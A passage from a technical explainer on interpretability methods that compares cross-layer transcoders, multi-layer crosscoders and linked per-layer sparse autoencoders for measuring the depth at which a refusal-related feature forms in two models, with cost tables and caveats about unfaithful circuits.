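A cross-layer transcoder applies the same rule to MLPs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as follows, where x_l is the residual stream at layer l and m_l is the MLP output:

```
f_l  = JumpReLU(W_enc^l x_l)
m̂_l  = Σ W_dec^(k→l) f_k                  over layers k ≤ l
loss = Σ_l ‖m_l − m̂_l‖²  +  λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c · ‖D_(l,i)‖ · f_(l,i))
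```

D_(l,i) is all of a feature's output directions joined into one long vector, and c is a constant.

| Dictionary | Each feature reads | Each feature reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic multi-layer crosscoder | every covered layer | every covered layer |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | one layer | that layer and later ones |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the stream at one layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones |

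Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases, on prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

Neither causal design extends easily to two models, because no layer of B is "later" than a layer of A. If every feature had to read one layer from each model, the auditor would again have to choose among the 1,536 pairs of layers. The auditor could instead train a separate causal dictionary for each model and match features between the two dictionaries by the tokens that activate them.

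### What it costs

According to McDougall and colleagues, the number of parameters in a multi-layer dictionary grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the computation in a simple implementation. This is because more layers usually mean more features, and each feature needs a direction at more layers. Software that skips inactive features makes the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers. It doesn't reduce the number of parameters, so McDougall and colleagues split them over many devices. They limited their crosscoders to four layers per model and trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

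With a fixed number of features, the parameters grow only in proportion to the number of layers, as Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, point out. If A and B both have 4,096-dimensional streams, the approximate sizes are:

| Dictionary for A and B | Total features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| one SAE after each of the 80 blocks | 1,310,720 | 11 billion |
| crosscoder on four layers of each model | 131,072 | 9 billion |
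| crosscoder on all 80 layers | 131,072 | 86 billion |
| crosscoder on all 80 layers | 1,310,720 | 859 billion |

Using four layers per model is feasible but leaves wide gaps between them. Gemma 3 12B has 48 blocks, like B, and its crosscoder's four sites are 7 to 12 blocks apart. A difference of four blocks, such as that between h_24 and h_28, could fall entirely between two sites.

Lindsey and colleagues found that limiting each crosscoder feature to a window of neighbouring layers performed about as well as using a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute, so the restriction doesn't save compute. At large compute budgets, full crosscoders needed about twice as much compute as separate SAEs to reach the same loss, but they described the whole model with far fewer active features.

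### A long direction does not prove that a layer has the feature

Demou and colleagues tested whether crosscoder features depend on many layers. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models, set the input from one layer at a time to zero, and measured how much each feature's activation changed. For each feature, they divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest one, which gives 8 if the feature depends equally on all layers and 1 if it depends on a single layer. In Pythia-410M the average was about 2. The same calculation with the lengths of the feature's directions instead of the activation changes gave more than 7.

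They conclude that standard crosscoders mostly fail to learn features that span layers. But the score could also be low because the residual stream carries a feature forward, so the encoder needs to read it at only one or two layers even if it is present at all eight.

Direction lengths can mislead too. The decoder can assign a direction to any layer whose activations correlate with the feature. If B detects weapon words at h_18 and computes the refusal at h_28, the refusal feature may have a long direction at h_18, ten blocks too early.

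The auditor can check each layer separately by fitting a linear map from h_l alone to the feature's activation and testing the map on new texts. The new texts should include questions about the history of weapons, so that a layer that only detects keywords scores badly.

Demou and colleagues propose a crosscoder whose directions at different layers share parameters. They also hide each layer's input from the encoder 5% of the time during training. This roughly doubled the features' dependence on several layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a language model classed 3,319 of the 16,384 features as representing a coherent meaning, compared with 405 for a standard crosscoder. However, hiding layers during training favors features that rely on several layers, so the increased dependence is weak evidence that Gemma itself spreads features this widely.

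### Linking separate SAEs

A cheaper approach is to train one SAE per layer and link their features afterwards. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2025), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, do this from the SAEs' weights alone, without running any text through the model. Their method has two steps:

1. Multiply each feature's output direction by its activation threshold θ, and divide its input weights and bias by θ. The SAE's output stays the same, but the directions now reflect the different scales of the layers.
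2. Find the one-to-one pairing of features that minimises the total squared difference between their weights.

A language model compared short descriptions of the paired features from Gemma 2 2B. Almost no pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, but a larger share did after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the early failures mainly to differences in sparsity. Their SAEs for layers 0 to 5 averaged 59 to 141 active features per token, while most later ones averaged 70 to 80. Choosing SAEs with more similar sparsity improved the results.

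They also tested the links by skipping a layer. They encoded the stream at one layer, replaced each feature with its partner, and decoded the result as the next layer's activation. From layer 10 onwards, this caused little loss in prediction quality.

Similarity in meaning declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers. If features lasted only five blocks, the simple model of lag would predict that a two-block mismatch makes 40% of shared features look exclusive. Five is probably too low, because the method links features by direction and can lose one whose direction drifts. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder allowed for drift, and many of its features had long decoder vectors at most layers.

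A one-to-one pairing gives every feature a partner, even if no similar feature exists, so the auditor should discard pairs with large differences. It also can't represent a feature that splits in two. Errors accumulate when pairings are chained. If each link has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five links in a chain are right only 59% of the time.

### Comparing ranges of depth

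Weights can link layers within A or within B because the residual stream largely keeps the same coordinates from block to block. They can't link A to B, which use different coordinates. For that step, the auditor can correlate the features' activations on the same texts, as Wang and colleagues did for Pythia and Mamba. Each chain of linked features then has a start, a peak and an end in both models. For the refusal feature, the result might be:

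| | Model A | Model B | Equal relative depth in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | h_13 | h_24 | 19.5 |
| Peak | h_16 | h_28 | 24 |
| End | h_22 | h_37 | 33 |

B has the feature but forms it about four blocks later than relative depth predicts. Repeating this measurement for many features would show whether B forms features late in general or only those related to refusals. The auditor could then train an ordinary two-model crosscoder at h_16 and h_28, a pair chosen from measurements.

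A feature's start and end depend on a cutoff, such as half its peak strength. The auditor should divide the strength at each layer by the typical length of the stream vector there, because the stream grows in a pre-norm model like A and would otherwise make features seem to peak too late.

### Choices that remain

A dictionary over several layers still requires choosing a kind of site, although one dictionary can combine two kinds. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder that read the residual stream before an MLP and reconstructed that stream and the MLP's output. Its features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, those present in both places, and those newly computed by the MLP. Demou and colleagues have not tested their design on attention and MLP outputs together.

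The auditor also has to decide how much weight to give each layer. Lindsey et al. and McDougall et al. normalise each layer separately. Even then, B would supply 48 of the 80 terms, or 60% of the loss, unless the auditor first averages over the layers within each model.

Scale can also affect which features the dictionary selects. Typical activation lengths differed by three orders of magnitude across the four models Ognev and colleagues used. When they added up the models' raw feature activations to choose the active features, Gemma supplied 93% of the total. Dividing each model's feature activations by their overall length gave all four models an equal share.

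A limit on the number of active features favours those that last across many layers. A feature that reduces the error by 1 at each of 20 layers reduces the total by 20, while one that reduces it by 3 at each of four layers reduces the total by only 12. The dictionary would keep the longer-lasting feature and could miss a brief but important step.

### When the dictionary skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs while misrepresenting how the model computes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small model with a known algorithm. The model takes four binary inputs, a, b, c and d, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first MLP makes the two comparisons and its second combines them. The transcoder reconstructed both MLPs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer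 features worked as a lookup table that gave the final answer directly.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. If a feature has directions of length 1 at 16 layers, its total length is 16 when the penalty adds up the lengths, but only √16 = 4 when it joins the directions into one vector, as the cross-layer transcoder does. An early feature can therefore write to many later layers with a smaller penalty than separate features would incur. This may not be the whole explanation. A researcher who commented on a blog post about the work, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, had tried adding up the lengths layer by layer for Qwen 3 and found little difference in how active features were spread over the layers.

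The post reports the same shift in real models. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while single-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same data had similar numbers at every layer. With a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the predicted token came from features in the first two layers, while with single-layer transcoders the contribution grew steadily with depth. The two sets of Gemma transcoders came from different developers, so differences in training may explain part of the difference in results.

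So the layer at which a cross-layer transcoder reads a feature is a poor measure of when the model forms it. In the audit, if A's transcoder takes more shortcuts than B's, refusal will seem to form earlier in A even if both models form it at the same relative depth. Weakly causal crosscoders may have the same problem, since their early features can also write to later layers. Separate SAEs avoid this problem because each one reads and reconstructs only its own layer, so they are safer for measuring depth.
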